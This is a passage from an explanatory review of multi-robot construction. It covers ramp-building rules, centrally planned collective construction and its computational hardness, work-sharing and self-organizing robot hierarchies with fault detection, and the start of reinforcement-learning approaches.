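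The proof uses an imaginary surface, the lowest one that covers the original ground without being steeper than *K* anywhere. If *h*(*y*) is the original height at a point *y*, the height of the surface at *x* is the largest value of *h*(*y*) − *K*|*x* − *y*| over all points *y*. The robot's deposits never rise above this surface, and each adds at least a minimum volume. The volume between the ground and the surface is finite, so the robot must eventually stop depositing. It stops only when nothing in its way is too steep, so it can then reach the goal.

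Napp and Nagpal also prove a lower limit in *Robotic Construction of Arbitrary Shapes with Amorphous Materials*. The finished ramp is at least as high everywhere as the lowest surface the robot could cross. Its exact shape depends on the order and size of the deposits but always lies between the two limits.

The guarantee holds only if the ground has no overhangs, the robot starts with room to back up, and the material stays where the robot puts it. Deposits don't have to be perfect cones, as long as their shape varies by less than *ε*. Several robots can take turns, because each one reads the state of the ramp from the ramp itself. If one gets stuck, the others can treat it as an obstacle and build over it. However, Napp and Nagpal demonstrated the rule in simulation, and a person steered their foam-depositing prototype by remote control. Thangavelu and Napp, in *Design and Simulation of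 a Multi-robot Architecture for Large-scale Construction Projects*, extended the idea to teams building access structures over rough ground, also in simulation.

Obtaining suitable material is a separate problem. In *Robot Excavation and Manipulation of Geometrically Cohesive Granular Media*, Treers, Soto and colleagues (2025) had a robot tear clumps from a pile of loose office staples, which hook together. The robot succeeded on 96% of its attempts when the researchers had scattered the staples into place, but on 77% when they had pushed the same number together from across the arena. It could sense how much it was holding but not how hard it had to pull, so it sometimes turned to leave with its load still attached to the pile. Separate tests showed that compressing staples makes them harder to pull apart. Treers and colleagues suspect that the robot's own digging compressed the pile, since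 most failures came late in a trial.

To get a particular shape, Napp and Nagpal add markers to the ground, and a compiler calculates their positions and heights. The robots treat each marker as an obstacle and build a ramp up to it, and together the ramps approximate the target to within a chosen error. The robots don't need to know the target or their own position, but there is again a blueprint, held in the terrain instead of in each robot. The robots must also be able to climb the target shape, and the compiler needs the shape of the original ground as input, so the method loses the advantage of working on unsurveyed ground.

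### Properties that hold only on average

Unlike the ramp rule, which guarantees its property every time, other methods achieve theirs only on average over many runs. For anyone who needs one working structure, the spread of results therefore matters more than the average. *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures* tests a way of choosing rules for simulated caterpillars that spin silk between two branches. In one test, the silk was meant to cover 80% of the available area. Over 100 simulations, two sets of rules gave averages of 79.9% and 80.7%, but the test allowed a standard deviation of up to 25 percentage points, so a single web could miss the target by a wide margin. The rules controlled thread density much more tightly, with averages of 6.7 to 7.1 lines per unit area against a target of 7, and a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

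Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania applied local rules to the strength of a material. *Design of nondeterministic architected structures via bioinspired distributed agents* simulates a swarm of tiny agents that lay down struts. An agent walks to the end of a strut and turns 60 degrees to one side. If a strut is already there, the agent follows it. Otherwise it lays a new one of a set length, stopping early if it runs into existing material. The agents produce a regular honeycomb when they make no errors, but random errors in their angles and lengths make the pattern irregular.

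Liu and colleagues tested 1,480 of these designs in a computer model and checked the model by 3D-printing some and pulling them apart. More disordered structures were weaker, but they stretched further and failed gradually, whereas regular honeycombs broke suddenly. This supports part of the case for building without a plan. In Penn Engineering's *No Plan, No Problem*, Jordan Raney, one of the study's senior researchers, calls step-by-step manufacturing "a brittle process".

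In another test, the sheet had two oval holes, which concentrate stress around them. Liu and colleagues calculated the stress across the whole sheet beforehand and gave it to the agents as a temperature map. The agents laid shorter, denser struts where the map was hotter. Their structures absorbed an average of 19.6% more energy before failing than regular ones of the same density, and were similarly strong. To find weak points without that central calculation, real robots would have to sense forces in the structure as they built it, and no such swarm exists yet.

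## Planning the whole job centrally

In central planning, one program works out what every robot will do at every moment before any of them moves. This fixes both the final shape and the order of work, whereas nobody could say in advance where Harvard's robotic ants would build their heap.

A central planning program can put the blocks in a workable order, keep robots out of each other's way and look for the plan that finishes soonest. People can also test the plan in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. *Construction with quadrotor teams* (Lindsey, Mellinger and Kumar, 2012) contrasts its own planner, which turns a blueprint into a fixed sequence of steps, with systems based on random behaviour. Those systems tolerate failures, but they need careful tuning and many robots or parts, and they guarantee a correct result only with some probability.

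A central plan for the whole job is hard to find, because even for one robot it is long and involves many blocks. Koenig and Kumar (2017) point out in *A Case for Collaborative Construction as Testbed for Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* that with a group, the planner must keep many robots busy at once in a tight space without letting them get in each other's way.

### The construction problem

Most planners work on a simplified version of the TERMES task called the multi-agent collective construction problem. Lam, Stuckey and colleagues define it in *Exact Approaches to the Multi-agent Collective Construction Problem* (2020) on a three-dimensional grid of cells, each the size of one block or one robot. The target is a height map, as in TERMES. The outermost ring of sites, called the border, stays free of blocks so that robots can come and go. An unlimited supply of blocks lies beyond the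 border.

Time advances in equal steps. In each step, a robot takes one of six actions:

- **Enter** the grid at a border site, with or without a block.
- **Leave** the grid from a border site, with or without a block.
- **Move** to one of the four neighbouring sites, if the two heights differ by at most one block.
- **Pick up** the top block of a neighbouring stack, if that block is level with the robot.
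- **Deliver** a block to a neighbouring stack, if that stack is as high as the one the robot stands on.
- **Wait**.

A robot carries at most one block. Two robots may not use the same site in the same step, whether to stand on it, take a block from it or put one there, and they may not swap places. These rules still let one robot drive into a site from the side while another is driving out of it. *Action Duration Generalization for Exact Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (Rameš and Surynek, 2024) prevents this by reserving both the first and the last site of every action until the action ends.

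The job is complete when only the target structure remains and all robots have left. The best plan has the shortest makespan and, among equally short plans, the smallest total number of steps that robots spend on the grid. Lam and colleagues need both criteria because minimizing only the total would favor using a single robot, which never has to avoid other robots, while minimizing only the makespan would allow spare robots to move around the site unnecessarily.

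These robots can build temporary ramps because, unlike robots that follow the compiled TERMES rules, they can remove placed blocks. Suppose the target is a column three blocks high on site 3, with sites 1 and 2 in a row between the border and the column.

| Action | Robot stands on | Heights of sites 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Place on 3 | Site 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Place on 2 | Site 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
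| Place on 3 | Site 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Place on 1 | Border | 1, 1, 2 |
| Place on 2 | Site 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Place on 3 | Site 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Remove from 2 | Site 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Remove from 1 | Border | 0, 1, 3 |
| Remove from 2 | Site 1 | 0, 0, 3 |

The column contains three blocks, but building it takes six placements and three removals. A column *h* blocks high with its own ramp takes *h*(*h* + 1)/2 placements and *h*(*h* − 1)/2 removals, or *h*² steps in all. Doubling the height therefore quadruples the number of steps, unless neighbouring columns can share a ramp.

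### Finding the shortest plan

Lam and colleagues were the first to find provably optimal plans for this problem. Their more successful method is mixed-integer linear programming, which expresses a problem as linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each possible action at each step has its own variable, which is 1 if the plan includes the action and 0 if it does not.

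Since the robots are identical, the program treats them as a flow instead of tracking each one. Whenever a robot without a block ends an action in a cell, a robot without a block must start the next action from that cell. The stacks form a second set of flows, each running from height zero at the start to its target height at the end. Either part would be easy to solve on its own, but the constraints that link them make the problem difficult. A stack grows by one exactly when a robot delivers a block there, and shrinks by one exactly when a robot picks one up.

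The solver first looks for a plan of four steps, the shortest length possible, and adds one step at a time until it finds a plan. This guarantees the shortest makespan, which is the number of steps from start to finish. The solver then reduces the total number of steps that robots spend on the grid.

Lam and colleagues also tried constraint programming. This version has variables for what the robot at each site is doing and where it will go next, and logical rules for which values can occur together. The solver rules out combinations that break a rule until only valid plans remain.

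Both methods were tested on six small structures, with up to 50 robots and a time limit of seven days. Mixed-integer programming found the best plan for all six, taking between 3 seconds and 5.7 days. The plans took 11 to 17 steps and used 27 to 44 robots, whereas a learned policy had taken up to 2,000 steps with far fewer robots. Constraint programming found plans with the same number of steps, but proved that its plan was the best for only one structure.

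Adding robots often made the problem easier and did not make it harder. More robots can finish in fewer steps, which keeps the program smaller because it needs a copy of every possible action for each step. Height is the main obstacle. Lam and colleagues report that buildings more than five blocks high need such long ramps, and therefore so many steps, that exact methods cannot solve the problem.

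### Splitting the structure

One remedy is to plan the structure in parts. *Multi-agent Collective Construction using 3D Decomposition* (Srinivasan, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this. The program starts with the tallest column and groups it with all the blocks of the structure that lie in a pyramid beneath its top, which could support the column or serve as steps up to it. It repeats this for the tallest column whose top is not yet in a group. It then works out an order for removing the groups and reverses it to get a building sequence. Finally, it uses the method of Lam and colleagues to plan each group.

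Several short plans are much easier to find than one long one, because computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables. However, the robots then take more steps to finish the job. With 20 robots, the full solver needed 1,115 seconds to find a 13-step plan for the first of the six structures. Planning it in parts took 241 seconds but produced a 48-step plan. When Srinivasan and colleagues let robots build independent parts at the same time, the plan shrank to 17 steps and the computing time rose only to 259 seconds.

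Another test used 100 randomly generated structures on a grid of 10 by 10 sites, four cells high. The full solver could not finish within its 10,000-second limit, whereas planning in parts took an average of 568 seconds.

A plan that takes longer to finish can use less robot time in total. For the fourth test structure, the fastest plan takes 17 steps, but its 42 robots spend a total of 429 steps on the grid. The plan made in parts takes 113 steps, but its robots spend a total of only 204 steps on the grid. A contractor who pays for robots by the hour might prefer the slower plan.

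### Why some structures defeat every planner

Faster computers would not remove the difficulty altogether. Rameš and Surynek (2024) prove in *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction* that even deciding whether a structure can be built is NP-hard, so there is no known way to decide this quickly for every structure.

The difficulty comes from ramps. Each site on a simple ramp is one block higher than the last, so the ramp's height depends on how long a path the robots can fit into the free space. Five empty sites in a winding row can hold a ramp five blocks high. If the five sites form a T, a ramp that starts at the foot of the stem can turn into only one arm, so it reaches only four blocks.

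The proof builds on the Hamilton circuit problem, which asks whether a closed route through a network can visit every point exactly once. This problem is already known to be hard, even for certain networks drawn on a grid. Rameš and Surynek turn any such network of *n* points into a structure that robots can build only if the network has a Hamilton circuit:

1. Every action has an opposite, so robots can build a structure exactly when they can take it apart. The proof therefore considers demolition.
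2. Each point of the network becomes a site. One corner site holds a column *n* blocks high, and the other *n* − 1 sites are empty. The columns around them are too high to reach at first.
3. Each layer of a ramp has at least one block fewer than the layer below, because the robot needs somewhere to stand. A ramp on *n* − 1 sites can therefore be at most *n* − 1 blocks high, which is just enough to reach the top block of the corner column. To get there, the robots have to use every empty site.
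4. The robot then has to carry the block down. If the ramp is not one continuous path, the robot must rearrange it first, but the only places to put its block are at the very top. The ramp must therefore be a single path through all the empty sites, and together with the corner column it forms the circuit.

Conversely, if the network has a Hamilton circuit, the robots can follow it to remove the corner column. They can then follow the circuit again to reach a neighbouring column one block higher, and go on to clear the rest.

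A fast method for deciding whether a structure can be built would therefore also solve the Hamilton circuit problem. The compiler by Deng and colleagues can still be fast because it does not use temporary ramps. The proof also concerns extreme cases, in which the ramp has to fill all the available space. Rameš and Surynek stress that the problem is hard only because there is nowhere to put a block down on the way, and their planner takes advantage of this.

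### Reversible ramps

The planner, called ReRamp, trades some maximum height for an easier search. It adds side ramps, which branch off the main ramp and at first rise away from it. A robot climbs a side ramp and moves its blocks, one at a time, until the ramp slopes the other way. The high end is now beside the main ramp, so the robot can step from it onto a part of the main ramp that would otherwise be several blocks out of reach. To come down, the robot reverses the side ramp again.

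The free space can therefore contain a branching route instead of one long path, and a computer can easily find a branching route that covers every free site. Rameš and Surynek prove that the height ReRamp can reach grows at least in proportion to the square root of the free area, which is enough for structures that are roughly cube-shaped. With one level of side ramps, the computing time grows at worst with the number of sites to the power of 7.5, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth.

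The table compares the planners on the six test structures. They ran on different but roughly similar computers.

| Method | Computing time | Makespan in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact plan, mixed-integer programming (Lam and colleagues) | 3 seconds to 5.7 days | 11–17 |
| Parts built one after another (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 12–377 seconds | 48–130 |
| Parts built in parallel where possible (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 198–759 seconds | 14–90 |
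| ReRamp (Rameš and Surynek) | 0.4–0.5 seconds | 46–388 |

Rameš and Surynek also planned a full-size, single-storey house made of TERMES blocks, with walls 58 blocks high. *A Tree-Based Algorithm for Construction Robots* (Kumar, Jung and Koenig, 2014) describes an earlier planner that minimises the number of times robots pick up and put down blocks. That planner would have needed more than 12 metres of free ground on every side for its ramps, whereas ReRamp used 1.29 metres. ReRamp found the plan in 195.6 minutes, less time than the exact solver had needed for a cube three blocks wide.

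The plan takes 208,388,442 steps to complete. If each step took ten seconds, which is less than a TERMES robot needs to pick up a block, the house would take 66 years to build. The 24 robots spend a total of about 474 million steps on the grid, so on average only two or three are working at any time. Rameš and Surynek want to spread the work more evenly in future versions, and they warn that foam blocks may not be stable enough for large structures.

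### Plans carried out by real machines

Flying robots don't need ramps. In 2011, quadcopters built *Flight Assembled Architecture*, an installation by the architects Gramazio & Kohler and the engineer Raffaello D'Andrea, at the FRAC Centre in Orléans, France. The tower was made of polystyrene foam blocks and stood nearly 20 feet (about six metres) high. According to Domus' *Architectures volantes* (2011), its 1,500 blocks formed a 1:100 scale model of a 600-metre "vertical village" for 30,000 people.

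D'Andrea told Domus that the vehicles were agile but had only limited intelligence. Motion-capture sensors in their surroundings made up for this. Popular Science's *Robots photo* (2011) describes a flying space about ten metres long, wide and high, full of these sensors, which could track up to 50 robots. On a building site, someone would have to install such a system before construction could start.

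*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that crawl over the structure like inchworms and need no external tracking. The software divides a digital model into cubes 6.5 centimetres wide and groups these into larger lattice blocks. It then works out the building order and the robots' paths, and sends the robots movement instructions over Wi-Fi. This central program is a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real robots and receives the positions of their joints.

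In one test, a single robot built a cube of 64 unit cells by placing only four large blocks. In another, two robots each built a staircase and then worked together on a bench, which held two people. The robots had to place the last two blocks of the backrest at the same time to avoid a collision. Smith and colleagues expect such steps to be harder to coordinate with more robots, since the whole group should not have to move at the pace of the slowest.

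Planners for robot arms deal with fewer machines but more complicated movements. *CAST* (Shaji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats two arms on overhead gantries as one robot with 18 joints and axes. One arm holds timber while the other nails it. The planner looks for the motion with the lowest total penalty for jerky movement, coming too close to obstacles and snagging the arms' cables. Computing a motion took 47 seconds on average. During the work, the program updated both its estimate of the arms' positions and the rest of the plan in about 0.3 seconds.

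The arms built a frame of two columns and a beam on a base. The planner penalises close passes but doesn't forbid them, so the smallest distance to an obstacle averaged 2.7 centimetres, against a target of 10. Shaji and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to a cautious collision model that treats the robots as larger than they are. The arms fixed the first column with two nails, and the researchers added two more by hand for stability. The researchers then changed the plan so that the robot put four nails into the second column.

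A plan that avoids every collision can still fail if a part slips when a robot pushes on it. The planner in *WRAP* (Hartmann, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates at each step whether the grippers, the table and the joints already made can together resist the push needed to insert the next part. If they can't, it looks for a different grip or has another arm hold the assembly.

In simulation, Hartmann and colleagues planned the assembly of a chair, a cross and a cube, with ten runs of each. Plans that accounted for insertion forces succeeded in all runs for the chair and the cross and in nine for the cube. Plans that ignored them, or considered only gravity, failed every time. This is strong evidence for testing a plan before anything moves, but the test's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. The block-building planners do not model forces at all. On real hardware, two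 arms assembled half a stool, with two legs, in seven actions.

### When an action overruns or the controller fails

A centrally planned group depends on its robots keeping to schedule. Suppose one robot is due to deliver a block at time step 5 and another to climb onto that block at time step 6. If the first robot is late, the second may face a climb two blocks high, or drive into a site that should be free but is still occupied.

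The simplest approach is to make all the robots wait at the end of each step until the slowest has finished. This keeps the plan valid but wastes time, since TERMES robots take about 15 seconds to pick up a block and 24 seconds to place one. Rameš and Surynek account for these differences when planning. For three small structures, plans based on the measured TERMES times were about 9% shorter on average than plans with added waiting. However, computing the plan for one structure took 1.7 hours instead of 4 minutes. The plans also use fixed durations, so an action that takes longer than expected still forces other robots to wait.

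In WRAP, if inserting a part takes too long, only the arms that depend on it stop. The others continue until they reach a point where they have to synchronise. Smith and colleagues' crawling robots correct small errors locally, without a new plan. A robot whose joints are out of position returns to its last valid position and approaches the target again slowly. The blocks also guide each other into place, so their placement can be off by up to about half the width of a unit cell.

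These methods handle delays and small deviations, but not a misplaced block or a robot that stops permanently. Lam and colleagues justify planning for ideal robots by saying that TERMES robots almost always climb, navigate and handle blocks successfully. That is reliable enough for a short plan but not for a long one. Even if only one action in a million failed, several hundred actions in the plan for the house would fail.

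After such a failure, the group needs a new plan. ReRamp's speed would help, because the robots could stop for half a second but not for days. But the construction problem starts with an empty site, and Rameš and Surynek have not tested ReRamp on a half-built structure with a mistake in it. Hartmann and colleagues leave replanning after larger failures to future work. CAST updates its plan during the job, but it measures only the arms and assumes each piece of timber is where the plan put it.

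The other objection is that one controller is a single point of failure. This matters less when the planning is complete before work starts, since each robot could carry its own part of the plan and would no longer need the planner. The robots would still need some way to coordinate their timing. The objection applies fully to the lattice robots, because the digital twin does all their planning and they would get no further instructions if the computer or the Wi-Fi failed. A system without a plan can also have a single point of failure, as the robotic ants depend just as much on their camera and projector.

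Course notes from the MIT Center for Bits and Atoms recommend central control for small systems, for robots that rarely fail, and for jobs where speed or accuracy is crucial. For larger systems, they describe distributed control as cheaper and more tolerant of faults. The physical cases with crawling robots and arms fit this advice, since none used more than two machines.

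## Shared work and temporary leaders

A central controller can stop the whole group if it fails, whereas independent robots lose time wandering. Radhika Nagpal, who led the TERMES project, suggested in 2014 that builders may eventually want "something in between the centralized and the decentralized system". According to the announcement that quotes her, Harvard University's *Self-organizing robots* (2014), central control helps a group recover quickly from problems.

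Researchers have explored two compromises. Robots can divide the work by dealing only with their neighbours, or they can form a chain of command in which any other robot can replace the leader.

### Equal shares of the remaining work

*Coordinating Construction of Truss Structures using Distributed Equal-mass Partitioning* (Yun, Schwager and Rus, 2009) presents a method for a team of robots to share the work of building a truss, a framework of rods and connectors. Some robots deliver parts and others assemble them. *Experiments in Decentralized Robot Construction with Tool Delivery and Assembly Robots* (Bolger, Faulkner and colleagues, 2010) describes how the method makes each assembly robot responsible for the area closest to it. The robots position themselves so that these areas contain roughly equal amounts of work.

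The original method treats the design as a density of material and ignores the order of work. In *Constraint-Aware Coordinated Construction of Generic Structures*, Stein, Schoen and Rus (2011) instead use a blueprint of separate parts and give each part a priority, called its "mass". The mass is zero if the part is already in place, has no support yet or would block the way to another part. The robots therefore divide up only the work they can do now.

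The cost function, which the robots try to make as large as possible, is the product of their shares:

*H* = *M*<sub>1</sub> × *M*<sub>2</sub> × … × *M*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the total mass of the parts assigned to robot *i*. For a fixed total, the product is largest when all shares are equal. If a robot takes a part of mass *φ* from a neighbour, the product of their two shares changes by

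(*M*<sub>self</sub> + *φ*)(*M*<sub>neighbour</sub> − *φ*) − *M*<sub>self</sub> × *M*<sub>neighbour</sub> = *φ*(*M*<sub>neighbour</sub> − *M*<sub>self</sub> − *φ*)

Taking the part therefore helps only if the neighbour's share is larger by more than the mass of that part. No other share changes, so a robot can work this out from the information its neighbours send. To compare parts held by different neighbours, it multiplies each result by the shares of its remaining neighbours. It then takes the part with the largest gain, provided the outlines of the shares would not overlap. Every such move increases *H*, which has an upper limit, so the exchanges eventually stop. The result may not be the best possible division, but no single move can improve it.

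Suppose three robots, A, B and C, share twelve pieces of mass 1, so each has four. C stops before placing any, and the other two leave it out of the calculation. A is closer and takes over all four of C's pieces.

| Step | A's share | B's share | Product | B's gain from taking another piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes over from C | 8 | 4 | 32 | 1 × (8 − 4 − 1) = 3 |
| B takes a piece | 7 | 5 | 35 | 1 × (7 − 5 − 1) = 1 |
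| B takes a second piece | 6 | 6 | 36 | 1 × (6 − 6 − 1) = −1 |

B stops there, with six pieces each. Yun and Rus (2010) show in *Adaptation to robot failures and shape change in decentralized construction* that their algorithms adapt to failed robots and to a changed design. A new design changes the amount of work in each area, so the same rebalancing can handle both. In Yun's doctoral thesis, *Coordinating construction by a distributed multi-robot system* (2010), simulated robots used the algorithms to build two- and three-dimensional structures. *Distributed Coverage with Mobile Robots on a Graph* (Yun and Rus, 2014) describes a later version for robots on a network of sites, in which each robot also needs information from its neighbours' neighbours.

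Stein and colleagues simulated the building of a model plane with 686 parts. The three assembly robots placed 220, 232 and 234 parts, and one that finished its own section moved to the tail and kept working there. They tested the plane and two box-like structures with at least 50 runs for each combination of robots, and every run finished without breaking a rule about the order of work.

Bolger and colleagues tested the delivery side of the method on four real robots. A delivery robot went to whichever nearby assembly robot reported the most remaining work. Over 12 runs, 45 of 48 deliveries succeeded, and the other three failed because of faults in one robot's arm. In three runs, the experimenters removed an assembly robot to simulate a breakdown, and the delivery robots switched to the other one. However, a robot spent more than two and a half minutes of each roughly seven-minute round trip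 waiting for the other delivery robot to leave the supply dock, a bottleneck that sharing the assembly work equally does not remove.

A removed robot is also an easy case because it stops requesting parts. In a partial failure, C's arm might jam while its radio kept reporting unfinished work, which would draw deliveries away from robots that could use them. C's neighbours would take over some of its pieces as their own shares shrank, but never the last one, because even a robot with nothing left to do would gain 1 × (1 − 0 − 1) = 0 from taking it.

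### Trading pieces and looking for gaps

In *Distributed Assembly with Online Workload Balancing and Visual Error Detection and Correction*, Worcester, Hsieh and Lakaemper start from a plan and let the robots adjust it as they work. The planning program gives each robot a starting piece on the outside of the structure, then assigns every other piece to the robot whose starting piece is closest. Before work begins, the program moves pieces between robots to even out their shares. Each robot then works from the far ends of its share back towards its starting piece, which it places last so that it doesn't block its own way.

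During the work, a robot asks for more pieces if it has nothing that it can build yet, or if its remaining work is below the average for itself and its neighbours by at least twice the average time to build a piece. Suppose a piece takes ten minutes, a robot has 20 minutes of work left and its two neighbours have 60 each. The average is about 47 minutes, so the robot is about 27 minutes below it. This exceeds the 20-minute threshold, so the robot asks for a trade. The neighbour agrees if it still holds the pieces and hasn't started on them. Robots prefer trades that give the same robot both a piece and its support, since they then spend less time waiting for each other.

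Worcester and colleagues simulated this on seven computers, each acting as one robot. For a cube of 512 pieces, increasing the team from three robots to seven cut the average completion time by 55%, while the number of messages rose by only 10%. Trading worked less well in a test where every piece in one layer had to be in place before the piece next to it in the following layer. Two robots ended up building 128 pieces each, while the other five built between 45 and 55, probably because robots could not trade across the boundary between those layers.

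The real robots never traded. There were only two, the structure had nine pieces, and a timed delay replaced picking up and placing each piece.

A separate set of trials tested error correction, with trading switched off. A third robot circled the structure with a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that measures depth. Its software simulated what the camera should see if every reported tile were in place, and compared this with the real scan:

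- If the simulated scan shows no points on a tile, the tile is hidden from the camera and its state is undetermined.
- If the simulated scan shows points but the real one shows none, the tile is missing.
- If both show points, the software divides the smaller count by the larger. A result of 0.7 or less also means that the tile is missing, and anything higher means that it is present.

For example, if a tile should produce 400 points and the camera records 240, the ratio is 0.6 and the software reports the tile missing. The scanning robot then holds an auction to choose which assembly robot will replace the tile. The bids depend on each robot's remaining work, the distance between the missing tile and that robot's supply of parts, and the number of pieces held up by the missing one.

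In 14 trials, the researchers removed 22 tiles. The scanning robot identified 12 as missing and reported the other ten as undetermined. It detected every missing large tile but none of the missing small squares and triangles. The software treats fewer than 100 points as zero, which may explain why the small tiles were undetermined. The robot also reported one tile missing that was still in place.

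An undetermined result is safer than a false report that the tile is present, because the robots are supposed to wait for a scan from another angle. In these trials, though, the scanning robot followed a fixed route, and a 55% detection rate is too low to rely on. The system is also better suited to missing tiles than to misplaced ones. It flagged a small cube where a long tile belonged, but Worcester and colleagues leave identifying misplaced tiles in general to future work. The auction only arranges a replacement, which is of little use while the wrong tile is in the way.

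### A chain of command that robots form themselves

Robots that trade work have no leader who can change the plan for everyone at once. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, let robots form a hierarchy among themselves and reorganise it during a mission:

1. Each robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one. It carries a map of the formation it wants to create.
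2. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other. If they agree to merge, one brain gives up its position.
3. The remaining brain gives each robot directly below it the part of the map that this robot must fill. Those robots recruit and instruct others in the same way.
4. Sensor readings pass up the hierarchy and instructions pass down, one link at a time, so the brain doesn't have to communicate with every robot.

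If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same map and goals. Leadership can also change to suit the task. In one experiment, robots reached a wall with two openings and voted for the larger. The first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on up to 12 real robots, a mix of drones and small wheeled robots. The robots completed all five types of mission, with at least five trials of each. In further trials with breakdowns, a drone's failure could cut off the ground robots below it, but the robots that were still connected carried on.

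In simulations of 65 robots, each robot had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing. The survivors regrouped and continued in all 100 trials. A 30-second loss of all communication left behind at most three robots.

Larger groups were less likely to form the hierarchy within the time limit. Groups of up to 125 simulated robots always succeeded, but about 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots ran out of time, as did about 20% of trials with 220 to 250.

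These tests covered robots that shut down and system-wide outages, which are fairly easy to notice. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) uses the hierarchy to deal with intermittent faults, errors that come and go. For example, one robot might occasionally give another the wrong relative position and gradually pull it out of formation.

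Most robots in this system receive position data from two "parents" above them. Before any fault occurs, each robot also looks for a backup path to the leader that avoids its parents. It estimates the cost of the path by repeatedly updating

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = the smallest value of (*s*<sub>*j*</sub> + *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>)

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the estimated cost of reaching the leader from robot *i*, and *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the cost of a link to robot *j*. The candidates for *j* are robots within range that are higher in the hierarchy and have no direct link to *i* already. A link costs more if *j* already serves many others. In one example, robot 11 normally received information from leader 1 through robots 4 and 8. Its backup path ran through robots 3 and 6, so it could avoid robot 8 when that robot sent false positions.

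Each robot then compares the two sources with a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln(probability of the parent's data if there is a fault ÷ probability if there is none)

The backup data show what the readings should look like without a fault. If the ratio is unusually high for at least half of the backup paths, the robot switches to a backup. It returns to its normal path once the readings settle, and a timer keeps it from switching back and forth too quickly.

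In simulations of 20 robots with one faulty parent, average detection accuracy rose from about 22% when the chance of a fault was 1% to about 90% when it was 50%. False alarms were also more common when faults were rare, with a rate of 33% in one low-noise test. The method is therefore weakest against occasional errors, which people are also likely to overlook. A benchmark in which the leader checked all the data was 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate when faults were very rare or communication was noisy, but only a few points more accurate when faults were moderately frequent.

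Oğuz and colleagues also simulated 200 robots, each with two faulty parents. At a fault probability of 10%, almost all the robots lost the formation within 25 seconds without protection. With protection, nearly all kept their places until the researchers raised the probability to 35% for 20 seconds. About half had dropped out by the end of this burst, and more than 30 were still in formation when the trial ended. Each undetected fault adds permanently to a robot's position error, so the error builds up even if only a small share of faults is missed.

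### When the leader is wrong

Only two of the five groups of researchers that tested these methods had robots put together a physical structure.

| Study | Real robots | Largest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bolger and colleagues | Four robots delivered parts but did not join them | – |
| Stein and colleagues | Four robots built a box from boards, eight times, with no errors in the order | 686-part plane |
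| Worcester and colleagues | Two robots assembled magnetic tiles, with a third scanning them | 512-piece cube |
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 12 robots moved in formation | 250 robots |
| Oğuz and colleagues | None | 200 robots |

Researchers have therefore tried the hierarchy only on robots that move. A robot can reverse a wrong turn it was ordered to make, but a misplaced block stays where it is. If a leader in the example with stacks A, B and C orders a robot to put a block on B before C is ready, the robots will create a cliff even though they pass the order down and carry it out correctly.

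Backup paths would not catch this error. They all begin at the leader, so they would all carry the same bad order, and comparing them would show no disagreement. Oğuz and colleagues assume that the leader has no faults and that at least one path to it is sound. Zhu and colleagues replaced leaders that had shut down, but did not test one that kept working and gave wrong orders. Even if the robots replaced such a leader, its successor would inherit the same map and goals, and the block would still be on B.

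Groups without a leader can also spread errors, because robots that trade work rely on each other's reports. But a false report first reaches a few neighbours, while a leader's order is meant for the whole group.

Letting robots refuse orders is one possible safeguard. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, robots could already depart briefly from their instructions to get round an obstacle. A building robot could similarly apply the TERMES safety checks before every placement. Whoever gave the order, it would then refuse to put the block on B, because C is lower. But if the leader had the wrong blueprint, every placement could pass these checks and the group would still build the wrong structure. To detect this error, the robots would need a copy of the right blueprint that the leader could not change.

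## Learned coordination

With traffic rules, central plans and work-sharing methods, a designer works out in advance how the robots should behave. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead writes a reward, a score for what the robots achieve, and the robots practise in simulation until they find behaviour that scores well. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into its next action.

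The main argument for learning is that nobody can write rules for every material, shape and mishap. According to *Reinforcement learning task planner for construction task, assisted by LLM* (2025), building sites change so much that traditional planning for groups of robots works poorly over long tasks. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues argue that writing a control system by hand becomes impractical as the robots grow in number and complexity, whereas learning needs little more than a reward. A policy may also find methods that its designers had not considered. In *Learning to Build* (2026), Wang, Kirschner and colleagues describe a policy that used a block as a counterweight so that the structure could lean out far enough to reach its target.

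### One policy for all the robots

In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Decentralized Collective Construction*, Sartoretti, Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots modelled on TERMES. The site was a 10-by-10 grid, four levels high, with a supply of blocks in each corner. As in the planning problem, the robots could build and remove temporary ramps.

At each step, a robot's network receives five grids of ones and zeros that mark the robot's own position, the positions of all robots, the blocks, the block supplies and the target structure. Each robot therefore sees the whole site, whereas a TERMES robot senses only its surroundings. The network then chooses one of 13 actions: move, pick up a block or put one down in any of four directions, or do nothing. The robots exchange no messages, and each treats the others as moving features of the site.

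Every action carries a penalty of 0.02 points, which encourages speed. The other rewards depend on whether a block belongs in the target structure and on the block's level, *n*, counted from the ground.

| Action | During building | Once the structure is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Place a block that belongs | +*n*² | +*n*² |
| Remove a block that belongs | −*n*² | −*n*² |
| Place a block that does not belong | 0 | −1 |
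| Remove a block that does not belong | 0 | +1 |

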